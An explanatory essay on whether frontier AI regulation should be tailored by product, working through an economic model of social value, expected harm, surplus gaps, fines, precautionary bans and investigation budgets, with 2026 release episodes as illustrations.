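# Should rules for frontier AI vary by product? Social value, expected harm and the case for and against tailored regulation

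## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Frontier AI regulation is the rules that governments apply to the most capable AI models and the powers of the agencies that enforce them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. People use such a model in many ways, some of which the developer never thought of, so nobody knows at release how much harm it will do. A regulator must still decide whether to allow the model, restrict who may use it, study it for a while, or ban it.

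Rules can be the same for every model or vary by model. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, the economists Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) argued for varying them. Unusually, they proposed to vary the regulator's own powers, giving an agency more money and more freedom to act for some products than for others.

### Two releases in the summer of 2026

The United States went through all four choices in about a month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within three days a government export directive forced it offline, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users, but has more safeguards. The order banned foreign nationals from using either one, including those inside the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the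 company suspended access for everyone, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that the controls had eased and that Fable was coming back.

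The administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. It asked the company to stagger the launch, which Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes as the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The government approved all of the about 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, examined the model, and OpenAI announced a general release in early July. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies need no permission and had received none.

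Fable's users and Anthropic both lost something during the two weeks without Fable, but its absence may have prevented some harm. To judge whether the losses were justified, a regulator needs a way to measure both them and the harm prevented.

### What a model is worth and what it may cost

A hypothetical model has one million users. Each would pay up to $50 for a month's use, the developer charges $30, and serving each user costs $10.

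Consumer surplus, written V, is what users gain from a product beyond what they pay, before subtracting any harm. Here each user gains $20, so V is $20 million a month. Profit, written π, is what the developer gains, and it also comes to $20 million. (The money already spent on training the model stays out of the sum, since no decision about release can bring it back.) Total surplus, or social value, is the two together:

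S = V + π = $20 million + $20 million = $40 million.

The surplus gap is the difference between total and consumer surplus, S − V, which in this set-up equals the developer's profit, π. It depends on the price as well as the product. If the developer cut the price to $20 and kept the same users, V would rise to $30 million and π would fall to $10 million. The gap would halve while S stayed at $40 million, even though the model had not changed. A fine that passes from the developer to its users also changes who holds the surplus but not the total.

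Harm, written h, is the uncertain part. Expected harm, E[h], is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that evaluators give the invented model a 90% chance of doing no harm, a 9% chance of doing $100 million of harm a month, and a 1% chance of doing $2.1 billion. Then

E[h] = 0.90 × $0 + 0.09 × $100 million + 0.01 × $2.1 billion = $30 million.

The worst case, which has a 1% chance of happening, accounts for $21 million of that figure, or most of it. If the evaluators had put the chance of the worst case at 2% and the chance of no harm at 89%, expected harm would be $51 million, more than the model is worth. A small disagreement about the probability of a rare event can therefore change whether the model's value exceeds its expected harm.

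At $30 million, expected harm is between V and S, and the surplus gap starts to matter. An agency that counts only what users gain calculates an average net loss of $10 million a month and wants the product off the market. An agency that also counts the developer's profit calculates a net gain of $10 million, even though the two agree on every fact. Figueroa and colleagues assume the first, consumer-minded kind of regulator, because many real agencies have a legal mandate to protect the public and none to protect profits. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose primary mandate is public health.

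### Three meanings of "flexible"

The same economists write that regulation should be "flexible and tailored". People use "flexible" in at least three senses, and a regime can be flexible in any one of them without being flexible in the others.

Flexible regulation can mean that rules differ between products. A product-specific rule is a requirement whose content depends on measured features of the product. For example, a statute might require thirty days of outside testing for any model that scores above a fixed mark on a hacking test, and none for models below it. If legislators never revise the statute and officials have no say in how it applies, it treats products differently but is otherwise rigid.

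A rule can also be adaptive, meaning that it changes as evidence arrives, and still be the same for all models on any given day. For example, every frontier model might have to go through the same period of testing, with a formula resetting the length of that period each January according to the previous year's count of serious incidents. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators begin with little information about them and the technologies keep changing. It proposes reviewing rules periodically and updating them as knowledge improves.

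Discretion differs from a product-specific rule because a developer cannot predict how its model will be treated by measuring the model. For example, a permanent law could let a named official delay any release for any reason. Its text would make no distinction between models, but outcomes would vary from model to model. The handling of GPT-5.6 came close to this. Axios described government and companies as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

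Actual regimes mix these features. According to a second Axios report, *Scoop* (August 2026), the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The line between open and closed is a product-specific rule. But the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so officials have wide discretion over which closed models it covers. Outsiders cannot easily check how officials use that discretion. The White House did not publish the framework, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

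An argument for one kind of flexibility does not support the other kinds. AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to revise the rules often. But that does not justify applying different rules to two models released on the same day, and it does even less to justify letting an official decide each case without a rule.

### Limits on firms and limits on the regulator

"Regulatory constraints" is also ambiguous. In the claim under study, it mainly refers to limits on the regulator, which determine what it may order, how much proof it needs and how much it can spend on investigations. Most readers will think instead of limits on firms, such as a duty to test, a fine or an order to withdraw a product.

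Londono (2026) draws the same contrast in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain frontier AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. Londono's constitutional concern is that this power endangers protected expression. Figueroa and colleagues worry instead that a regulator with badly chosen powers will ban or investigate products too readily or not readily enough.

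Limits on a regulator can matter more than the duties a law places on firms. One proposed US framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on the proposal, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect on developers would then depend on how many models CAISI has the staff and tools to evaluate in time, so a budget cut would weaken the rule even if its text stayed the same.

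Legal limits on a regulator can also fail if they don't cover every tool that can keep a model from its users. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and the White House official who disputed the green light for GPT-5.6 said the order bars any mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had used a different power, the export directive, to take Fable off the market. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

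Figueroa and colleagues reduce the tools to three. Their regulatory regime has the form (L(·), ϕ, r̄):

- L(h) is the fine the regulator imposes once someone has proved harm of size h.
- ϕ is the probability that a precautionary ban succeeds. A precautionary ban removes a product from the market without proof that it is harmful. At ϕ = 0 the regulator can never do this and at ϕ = 1 it always can. Values in between stand for political and judicial obstacles.
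- r̄ is a ceiling on the regulator's chance of discovering the harm by investigating, and stands for its budget.

The regulator's power to impose bans and its budget affect the developer only through what the developer expects the regulator to do. The fine schedule constrains both parties directly, because a cap on fines limits what the regulator can charge and what the developer can lose.

### Where the claim comes from

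The working paper, dated February 9, 2025, describes a game between one firm and one regulator. The firm divides limited resources between developing its product and studying the harm the product might do, and the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. The regime is in place before either moves. Near the end of the introduction, Figueroa and colleagues conclude that "a regulator should face different constraints, in terms of resources and discretionary power", according to the product's social value (S), its expected harm (E[h]) and the "wedge" between consumer and total surplus (S − V).

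So the claim concerns rules that differ between products. The regulator has discretion only within limits that someone else, in practice a legislature, has tailored to each product beforehand. In the model, those limits do not change as evidence comes in.

The economic model also covers only products that are hard to modify once their harm comes to light, such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco. Probably not every frontier AI model fits that description. Fable and Mythos share their underlying capabilities but differ in their safeguards, which suggests that a developer can change how dangerous a hosted model is without withdrawing it. An open model that thousands of people have already downloaded fits better. The economic model does allow for some repair, since a fine can represent money that the firm must spend on reducing the harm.

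Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus published a revised version, *Regulation and responsible innovation*, in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2026. They drop the sentence about the three quantities and shift the emphasis from what a product is worth to whether firms or regulators can learn about its harm more cheaply. They want fines, ban powers and budgets to reflect this as well as "the product and industry characteristics". They suggest that regulators should do most of the investigating in aerospace, where methods for evaluating harm are well established, and that firms should do most of it on digital platforms.

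The formal results still contain the older claim, though. The published model assigns powers by comparing expected harm with V and with S, and its main numerical examples set V = 1 and S = 2, the same proportions as in the invented model above. The 2025 sentence is still more useful to examine, because it names the quantities a legislature would have to know. Both versions are theory with numerical illustrations, and neither tests the claim against a real agency's record.

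### The rival prescriptions

Figueroa and colleagues set their conclusion against proposals that would treat all new technologies alike. Four such prescriptions recur in debates about AI.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds in an economic model that liability outperforms restrictions set in advance in many scenarios, although the best choice still depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefit. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also want liability to be the key instrument for AI. (The 2026 journal article cites them as supporters of regulation in advance, which is the approach they criticise.)

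Approval before release means that a developer must submit evidence and obtain the regulator's consent before it may offer a product.

A ban until safety is shown keeps a whole class of products off the market, or even out of development, until someone demonstrates that they are safe. The nearest well-known proposal is a 2023 open letter. Kretschmer and colleagues recount that it called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while they developed shared safety protocols.

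Under permissionless innovation, developers release what they like without special rules, and general law deals with any damage. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* presents informal, non-enforceable standards as a way to reconcile this position with demands for more responsibility. Defenders of permissionless innovation object to any requirement to prove safety first. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* calls that a demand for "trials without error" and draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that making new things harder to try also forgoes chances to reduce existing hazards.

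Each of these is a uniform rule, meaning that the same requirement applies to every product in a class. Uniform rules can still place very different burdens on different developers. Under strict liability, for example, a developer owes $100 million if its model does $100 million of damage and nothing if the model does no harm, and no official has to predict the harm in advance. Anyone arguing for tailoring the regulator's powers has to show that it improves on a single rule whose results already vary with the product.

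## Social value against expected harm: when to allow, investigate or ban

To make their case for tailoring, Figueroa and colleagues first work out what a planner would do if the planner made every decision and counted everyone's gains and losses. They then look for limits that would lead a real regulator to make the same choices. Whether those limits should vary by product therefore depends on how much the planner's choices vary.

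### Who moves when

The firm spends a share p of its limited resources on pre-release harm research, and the more it spends there, the less likely the product is to ever work. The research reveals the product's harm, h, to everyone with probability p, and otherwise reveals nothing. At the start, neither the firm nor the regulator knows h, but both know how likely each level of harm is.

If the product works, it goes on sale and the regulator then acts. If the research has revealed h, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and sets a fine. If it hasn't, the regulator can try to ban the product at once or investigate. By investigating, the regulator learns h exactly with probability r and otherwise learns nothing. An investigation costs c(r), and each extra point of probability costs more than the one before. After a failed investigation, the regulator either allows the product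 or tries to ban it.

Two of the simplifications matter for AI. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot investigate a product before it goes on sale, although CAISI did so with GPT-5.6. They also assume that the product earns nothing and harms nobody during the investigation.

That second assumption removes a choice that health systems regularly face. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "approval with research", where patients get a treatment while a study runs, from "only in research", where only people in the study get it. The choice determines who bears the risk and who misses the benefit during the study. In the economic model, nothing happens during that time, so the two options are equivalent. For a frontier model they differ. Fable's users lost two weeks of service, but investigating Fable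 while it was still on sale would have exposed the public to whatever harm it could do.

### When to allow and when to ban

The planner weighs harm against total surplus, S. Fines drop out of the sum, since they leave the total unchanged. The planner follows two rules:

- If someone has discovered h, allow the product when h ≤ S and ban it otherwise.
- If nobody has discovered h, even after an investigation, allow the product when E[h] ≤ S and ban it otherwise.

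Under these rules, uncertainty alone does not justify a ban. A product that might do terrible damage stays on sale if the damage is unlikely enough relative to the product's value. But the planner sometimes bans a product without proof of harm, when an investigation has failed and expected harm exceeds social value, S. Banning every product until it is shown to be safe would therefore be right for some products but would sacrifice the value of others.

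Figueroa and colleagues also reject approval regimes that put the whole burden of proof on the firm, because these leave no room for the regulator's own investigation. The objection matters less in practice than it seems to, because they count the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of firms' data as investigation, while noting that the agency seldom runs clinical trials itself.

### How hard to look

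An investigation is worth doing only if it might change the decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves the general result that information has positive value if and only if some possible finding would make a choice that was best beforehand no longer best.

A planner who investigates with success probability r expects to gain

r × E[max(S − h, 0)] + (1 − r) × max(S − E[h], 0) − c(r).

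If the investigation succeeds, the planner keeps the product only when h is below S, which is worth E[max(S − h, 0)] on average. If it fails, the planner goes by expected harm, and gets either S − E[h] from allowing the product or zero from banning it. The best r, written r*, is the point where a little more certainty costs exactly what it is worth. Lemma 1 in the article gives the condition, with c′ standing for the cost of a little more certainty:

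c′(r*) = E[max(h − S, 0)] when S ≥ E[h],

c′(r*) = E[max(S − h, 0)] when S < E[h].

The right-hand side is the average loss from the mistake the planner would otherwise risk. That mistake is leaving a product on sale whose harm exceeds its value when S is at least E[h], or banning a product that was worth having when S is below E[h].

For example, if a product does no harm with probability 0.9 and $10 million of harm with probability 0.1, its expected harm is $1 million. If an investigation costs r²/2, in millions of dollars, then c′(r) = r, and r* equals the average loss from deciding without evidence. At S = 2, the planner would allow the product without evidence and lose 10 − 2 = 8 with probability 0.1, so r* = 0.8. At S = 0.5, the planner would ban it and lose 0.5 with probability 0.9, so r* = 0.45.

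| Social value S ($ million) | Decision if the investigation fails | Finding that would change it | r* | Cost of investigating ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ban | Harmless | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Either | The opposite of what the planner assumed | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Allow | Harmful | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Allow | Harmful | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 10 or more | Allow | None | 0 | 0 |

The planner investigates most at S = 1, where social value equals expected harm. Below that point, a mistaken ban sacrifices more when the product is more valuable, so the planner investigates more as value rises. Above it, extra value offsets more of the possible damage from a mistaken approval, so the planner investigates less. Proposition 2 in the article establishes the same pattern for any distribution of harm. But the decline can be slow. At S = 4, where social value is four times expected harm, the planner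 still wants a 60% chance of learning the truth.

The same peak appears in other models. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the available choices. *Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure*, a study of sickle cell disease, gives an example. If a health system would pay $115,000 for an additional year of healthy life, the cure and standard care are equally likely to be the better buy, and settling every uncertainty would be worth $224,100 per patient. At $150,000, the cure is the better buy in 66% of the simulations, and the value of settling every uncertainty falls to $88,900 per patient.

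The peak also means that the advice Figueroa and colleagues give in the 2025 working paper, that regulators should generally have more resources for products they expect to be more harmful, holds only up to a point. In the 2026 article's numerical examples, which hold S at 2, the efficient chance of discovering the harm rises from 0.29 to 0.76 as expected harm rises from 1.22 to 2.01. It then falls to 0.64 when expected harm reaches 2.46, because the planner is by then fairly sure that a ban is right.

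The AI model with one million users, a social value of $40 million a month and expected harm of $30 million is close to the peak. Discovering its true harm would be worth 0.09 × $60 million + 0.01 × $2,060 million = $26 million a month. If the evaluators gave the worst case a 2% chance instead of 1%, the planner would ban the model, and discovering its true harm would be worth 0.89 × $40 million, about $36 million a month. So evaluators who disagree about whether to allow a model may still agree that an expensive investigation is worthwhile.

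### When a small investigation is worthless

In Proposition 1 of the article, the planner investigates every product whose harm is still unknown at least a little. This result assumes that the first bit of investigation costs almost nothing and that an investigation reveals a product's harm either fully or not at all.

Real investigations have start-up costs. In the example above, the net gain from investigating at the best level happens to equal the money spent, so it is about $100,000 at S = 0.5 and $180,000 at S = 4. If opening any investigation cost another $150,000, the planner would investigate only the more valuable product.

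Evidence also tends to arrive in pieces, and a small piece may not be enough to change the decision. At S = 2, the planner allows the product as long as the chance that it is harmful stays below 20%. That chance starts at 10%, so a quick test that can move it only to 5% or 15% makes no difference. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) finds that when the evidence is of the kind least useful for the decision, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. An agency that briefly checks every AI model may therefore get less for its money than one that studies a few models closely.

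### Two products with the same expected harm

Very different risks can have the same expected harm. Suppose one AI product causes many small harms, such as billing errors, which add up to either $0.5 million or $1.5 million with equal probability. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage and otherwise causes none. Expected harm is $1 million for both.

If each has a social value of $2 million, the planner does not investigate the error-prone product, because even its worst-case harm is below that value. For the potentially catastrophic one, r* is 0.998. Figueroa and colleagues state that, in general, if the average harm stays the same and the possible harms spread further apart, the planner investigates at least as much. They summarise this as more value in learning when harm has a "higher variance", which is a little loose, because r* depends on how much of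 the possible harm lies beyond S. For example, a product that does $0.5 million of harm with probability 0.995 and $100.5 million with probability 0.005 also has expected harm of $1 million, and its variance is more than five times that of the product in the table. But at S = 2 its r* is only 0.49, compared with 0.80 for the product in the table.

The comparison assumes both harms are equally easy to find. In practice, billing errors turn up in customer complaints, while a flaw that matters once in a thousand cases takes a long search to find. If investigating the second product cost five times as much at every level of r, r* would fall from nearly 1 to 0.2.

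The source of the one-in-a-thousand probability also matters. It may be the probability that the product has a dangerous flaw, which an investigation can check. Or it may be the probability that a product everyone already understands will cause a disaster in any given month. No investigation can predict when that would happen. In the economic model, this second product has a known harm of $1 million, so the planner allows it at S = 2 and stops investigating. Misuse of AI models probably involves both kinds of uncertainty, since a tester can measure whether a model helps with an attack but not whether someone will attempt one.

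If nobody learns anything, the planner treats the two products identically and allows both. Many people would want stricter treatment for the one that might cause a $1 billion disaster, even though the average harm is the same. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists possible extreme risks among the distinctive features of emerging technologies. The planner's rules don't allow for extra caution about such risks, and they require probabilities that people can agree on, which may not exist.

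### From no rules to fines to authorization

An older economic model does allow for such caution, and it asks which kind of regime suits which level of risk. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, describe a firm that must pay for research before it has anything to sell. If the research succeeds, the firm's new activity turns out to be harmful with probability β and beneficial otherwise. An agency that wants the best for society as a whole chooses among four regimes before the firm invests:

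- laissez-faire, or no rules
- penalties, which the firm pays if the agency later proves harm
- lenient authorization, which permits anything that the agency has not found harmful
- strict authorization, which permits only what the agency has found beneficial.

When a fine cannot exceed the firm's profit, the best regime moves down this list as β rises, and penalties and lenient authorization do equally well over a middle range. Suppose, for example, that each unit of activity earns the firm 1 and brings society a gain of 5 if it is beneficial or a loss of 2 if it is harmful, and that the agency finds conclusive evidence half the time. Under their formulas, having no rules is best up to a 29% chance of harm, and penalties are best from 29% to 44%. Penalties and lenient authorization tie between 44% and 77%, and strict authorization is best above 77%.

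Laissez-faire can be the best regime even for an activity with a one-in-four chance of being harmful. The firm keeps only a fifth of what society gains from a good innovation, so it already does too little research, and the prospect of fines discourages it further. When harm is unlikely, society loses more from the forgone research than it gains from the harm the fines prevent. If innovation needed no costly research, laissez-faire would never be the best regime. A regulator is in a similar position once a developer has trained an AI model, because the research is already done. It will be tempted to set a stricter rule than the one it would have announced in advance, and developers who foresee this will invest less in the next model.

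Immordino and colleagues represent a society's fear of catastrophe by giving extra weight to losses. If the loss in the example rises from 2 to 5, laissez-faire and penalties are no longer the best choice at any chance of harm. Lenient authorization is best up to a 58% chance, and strict authorization is best above that. They also find that races between innovators favour stricter regimes, because racing firms need less encouragement to do research. Both results point towards authorization for frontier AI, where several companies compete to build the most capable model and some possible harms would cost more than any developer could pay.

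However, if fines have no upper limit, authorization is never the best choice, because a fine can vary with the severity of the harm, while an authorization can only be granted or refused. The case for moving from fines to authorization therefore depends on developers being unable to pay for the worst harms, and a small company can pay much less than a very rich one.

Immordino and colleagues cite the FDA's rules for medical devices as evidence. Manufacturers typically need no approval before selling devices in the lowest-risk class. For the middle class, they must usually show that a device is equivalent to one already approved, and for the highest-risk class they usually need clinical trials. This shows that a regulator can run a graded system, but not that the boundaries between the classes are in the right places.

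The model assumes that the agency has a fixed chance of finding evidence, so it cannot be used to work out how hard the agency should look. Combined with the planner's benchmark, the model suggests that decisions should become steadily stricter as a product gets riskier, while the effort spent on investigating should rise and then fall.

### What an AI model's social value includes

Both economic models take the product's value as given, but for an AI model it is hard even to say what that value should include.

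A ban destroys only the value that users cannot get elsewhere. Suppose that the million users who value a model at $50 a month could switch to a rival that they value at $45, with the same price and running cost. A ban would then destroy $5 million of value a month rather than $40 million. Health agencies already reason this way. Claxton and colleagues, for example, start from a treatment's expected effect on health relative to its alternatives. But the regulator must then also compare the model's expected harm with the rival's. The ban would destroy $5 million of value in either case, but it would prevent $30 million of expected harm if the rival is harmless and none if the rival is just as dangerous.

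Some models have closer substitutes than others. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks three releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usage of competing models did not visibly change. Usage of other models did not visibly fall when Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared either, which suggests that those two releases expanded the market. The data exclude people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly, and they measure how much people use a model rather than how much they would miss it. A withdrawal like Fable's gives regulators more relevant evidence because it shows where users go when a model disappears.

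Benchmark scores are a poor way to estimate S. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Customers still pay for the closed models, so they must be getting something that the scores don't measure. The paper also found that no single model dominates across uses and that the leading models change often, so an estimate of S made at release could be out of date within months.

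Greater capability also tends to raise both value and potential harm. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to both defenders and attackers. If S in the two-outcome example doubles from 2 to 4 and the possible harm doubles from 10 to 20, the value of discovering the truth also doubles, and the planner investigates more instead of less. Figueroa and colleagues report that their results still hold when harm depends on consumer surplus, but only under additional assumptions.

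People who never use a model can still benefit from it. When a company uses one to repair a widely used program, everyone who runs the program is safer. The definition S = V + π leaves out these benefits, although h includes harm to anyone. A regulator that applied this definition literally would be too quick to ban models with large public benefits. The benefits of an investigation can also extend beyond the model investigated. Claxton and colleagues include the benefits to future patients when they value research on a treatment, and a flaw that an agency finds in one AI model may well exist in its successors. If it does, calculating r* from a single model's value understates how much investigation is worthwhile.

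A model's value and harm both depend on who has access to it. Suppose a model has a social value of $1 million and an expected harm of $1 million, so the planner is indifferent between allowing and banning it. If a group of vetted companies accounts for $600,000 of the value and only $100,000 of the harm, releasing the model to them alone yields a net gain of $500,000. The planner in the economic model can't choose this, because a product there is either on the market or off it. The US government chose something similar for Mythos. The value to vetted companies might also fall below $600,000 with a wider release, since a tool for finding security flaws is worth more to defenders while attackers don't have it.

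## The gap between consumer and total surplus: why a regulator's powers might depend on who gains

The planner counts everyone's gains and losses, but a consumer-minded regulator does not. Besides the FDA, Figueroa and colleagues cite the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Europe's national consumer watchdogs as examples. They describe their regulator as giving profit less weight than consumer surplus, but their formal model gives profit no weight.

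If the regulator allows a product that does harm h and the developer pays a fine L(h), the regulator counts a net benefit of V − h + L(h). The fine is a gain because it goes to consumers. The regulator's cut-offs therefore differ from the planner's, as Proposition 4 in the article sets out:

- If someone has discovered h, the regulator allows the product when h ≤ V + L(h).
- If nobody has discovered h, even after an investigation, the regulator allows the product when E[h] ≤ V and otherwise tries to ban it.

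The planner's cut-off is S in both cases. V is smaller than S, so the regulator is more cautious than the planner. A large enough fine can correct this once the harm is known. But the regulator cannot impose a fine without proof of harm, so fines don't stop it from banning a product that nobody has managed to learn anything about.

### Same value, same risk, different treatment

The three products below have the same risk (a 10% chance of $10 million of harm) and the same investigation costs as the earlier two-outcome example. For now there are no fines.

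| $ million, except r | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus V | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Profit π | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Social value S | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Planner's decision if the harm stays unknown | Allow | Allow | Ban |
| Regulator's decision if the harm stays unknown | Allow | Ban | Ban |
| Efficient chance of discovering the harm, r* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Chance the regulator chooses | 0.85 | 0.95 if it cannot ban without proof, 0.45 if it can | 0.27 |

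A and B are equally valuable and equally risky. The regulator allows A but wants to ban B only because B's developer keeps more of the value.

The regulator also investigates A too much. If A is harmful, leaving it on sale causes society a net loss of 10 − 2 = 8, but the regulator ignores the developer's profit and counts a loss of 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. With a 0.1 probability of harm, the regulator's expected loss is 0.85 instead of 0.80. For B the regulator counts a loss of 9.5, or an expected loss of 0.95, if the product must stay on sale until someone proves harm. Fines would make the problem worse, because the regulator would also investigate to collect them.

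The bias is reversed for C. The planner would ban C if it had no evidence, so the purpose of an investigation is to find out whether C is harmless and can be allowed. Allowing a harmless C is worth 0.8 to society but only 0.3 to the regulator, so the regulator investigates only enough to have a 27% chance of learning the truth.

These mistakes differ greatly in cost. A regulator with full power to ban B does so whenever an investigation finds nothing, which cuts society's average gain from $1.32 million to about $710,000. If the law forbids such bans, the regulator investigates B too much, but that costs society only about $11,000. At least in this example, a legislature should worry much more about the power to ban than about an overly generous budget.

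### Weak powers and early bans

The regulator can also try to ban a product before investigating it. Under Proposition 3 in the article, it investigates first if and only if

(1 − ϕ)(E[h] − V) ≤ ρc′(r̂) − c(ρ).

Here r̂ is the chance of discovery that the regulator would choose with an unlimited budget, and ρ is the smaller of r̂ and the budget ceiling r̄. The left side is the regulator's expected loss if it has no evidence and its ban may fail. The right side is its gain from investigating, after costs.

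If a ban is certain to succeed (ϕ = 1), the left side is zero and the regulator investigates first, since it can always ban the product later. If a ban might fail, the regulator may prefer to try one immediately and investigate only if it fails, which gives it two chances to remove the product. For product B without fines, the regulator does this when a ban's chance of success is above zero but below about 53%.

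A tight budget can also encourage an agency to seek a ban without investigating first. Suppose attempted bans succeed 60% of the time. An agency that can afford its preferred investigation of B, which has a 65% chance of discovering the harm, investigates first. If the legislature limits the budget so that this chance is at most 40%, the agency tries to ban B at once. A new AI agency with a small staff and untested legal powers would be in much the same position, so a legislature that cut its budget to restrain it might get more bans.

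### The limits that correct the bias

Proposition 6 gives the limits under which the regulator makes the same decisions as the planner. These limits depend on where expected harm lies relative to V and S.

| Limit | Low expected harm: E[h] ≤ V | Moderate: E[h] between V and S | High: E[h] ≥ S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Unrestricted: anything from 0 to π | At least h − V, for h from V to S | Maximal: π, for h from 0 to S |
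| Precautionary ban | Irrelevant: any ϕ from 0 to 1 | Forbidden: ϕ = 0 | Permitted: ϕ = 1 |
| Investigation budget | Capped at r* | Capped at r* | Capped at r* |

Product A belongs in the low column, B in the moderate one and C in the high one. The moderate column runs from V to V + π, so its width is π. The more of a product's value the developer keeps, the wider the range of expected harm over which a consumer-minded regulator would wrongly ban it. This is why the claim includes the "wedge" between consumer and total surplus.

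The minimum fine of h − V compensates consumers for their net loss. If investigators find that B does $1.2 million of harm, the planner keeps it on sale because it is worth $2 million. But consumers lose $0.7 million, so the regulator bans it unless the developer pays a fine of at least that much.

The entry for fines in the low column seems too permissive. If investigators found that A did $1.8 million of harm, the regulator would wrongly ban it unless it could impose a fine of at least $0.3 million, even though A's expected harm was low. The article's proof shows that the same holds for any discovered harm between V and S. Fines are unrestricted only if harm never falls in that range, as in the two-outcome example.

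In the high column, the regulator must collect the developer's entire profit, even when it finds C harmless, in order to investigate C enough. Few courts would accept that as a fine. Figueroa and colleagues also interpret fines as permits for using a product. That interpretation fits better, but a permit that costs all the profit leaves the developer with little reason to make the product.

A legislature could also satisfy all three columns with a simpler regime that sets the fine at the full profit in every case and allows precautionary bans only when expected harm is at least S. The ban rule and the budget would then depend on social value and the distribution of harm, and the surplus gap would affect only the size of the fine. The regulator needs restraining because of the gap, but the legislature doesn't have to measure the gap to decide which products the regulator may ban.

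The legislature has to know whether expected harm exceeds social value. If it knows that, it also knows what should happen when an investigation fails and could write the answer into law, so in effect it delegates only the investigation.

### How little weight profit should get

Economists who study monopoly regulation usually allow for regulators between the two extremes. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (2025) and *Undominated monopoly regulation* (2024) both multiply profit by a weight α, where α = 0 means the regulator cares only about consumers and α = 1 means it cares about total surplus. Adding this weight to the model of Figueroa and colleagues shrinks the range of wrongful bans from π to (1 − α)π. The regulator would then allow product B if α were at least 1/3. Giving profit a small weight can therefore remove much of the need for special limits.

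The usual argument for giving profit less weight is that company owners are richer, on average, than customers. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, accepts this but argues that taxes and transfers can redistribute the same amount at a lower cost, leaving both groups better off. Kaplow adds that even a competition agency that aims to redistribute income shouldn't ignore profit completely. If a merger costs consumers 1 and earns firms 10, people on low and middle incomes may receive enough of the 10 to gain overall.

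The argument is even weaker when the customers are companies, as many customers of frontier models are. Farrell and Katz (2006) note in *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust* that a consumer standard then favours the firms that buy over the firms that sell, and they know of no evidence that the buyers' shareholders are poorer than the sellers'.

### Choosing a consumer-minded regulator on purpose

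Farrell and Katz agree that competition policy should ultimately aim at total surplus, but they point out that this doesn't mean each agency should pursue it directly. Similarly, a defence lawyer argues for one side even though the aim of the trial is justice.

One reason to want a regulator that counts only consumer surplus is that firms choose what to propose. Suppose a developer could release either of two versions of a model. The loosely guarded version would earn it $5 million and leave consumers $2 million worse off after harm, for a total gain of $3 million. The well-guarded version would earn it $3 million and leave consumers $2 million better off, for a total gain of $5 million. A regulator that counted total surplus would accept either, so the developer would release the loosely guarded one. A regulator that counted only consumer surplus would reject that version, so the developer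 would release the well-guarded one. But if the developer could not build the well-guarded version, this regulator would block a total gain of $3 million.

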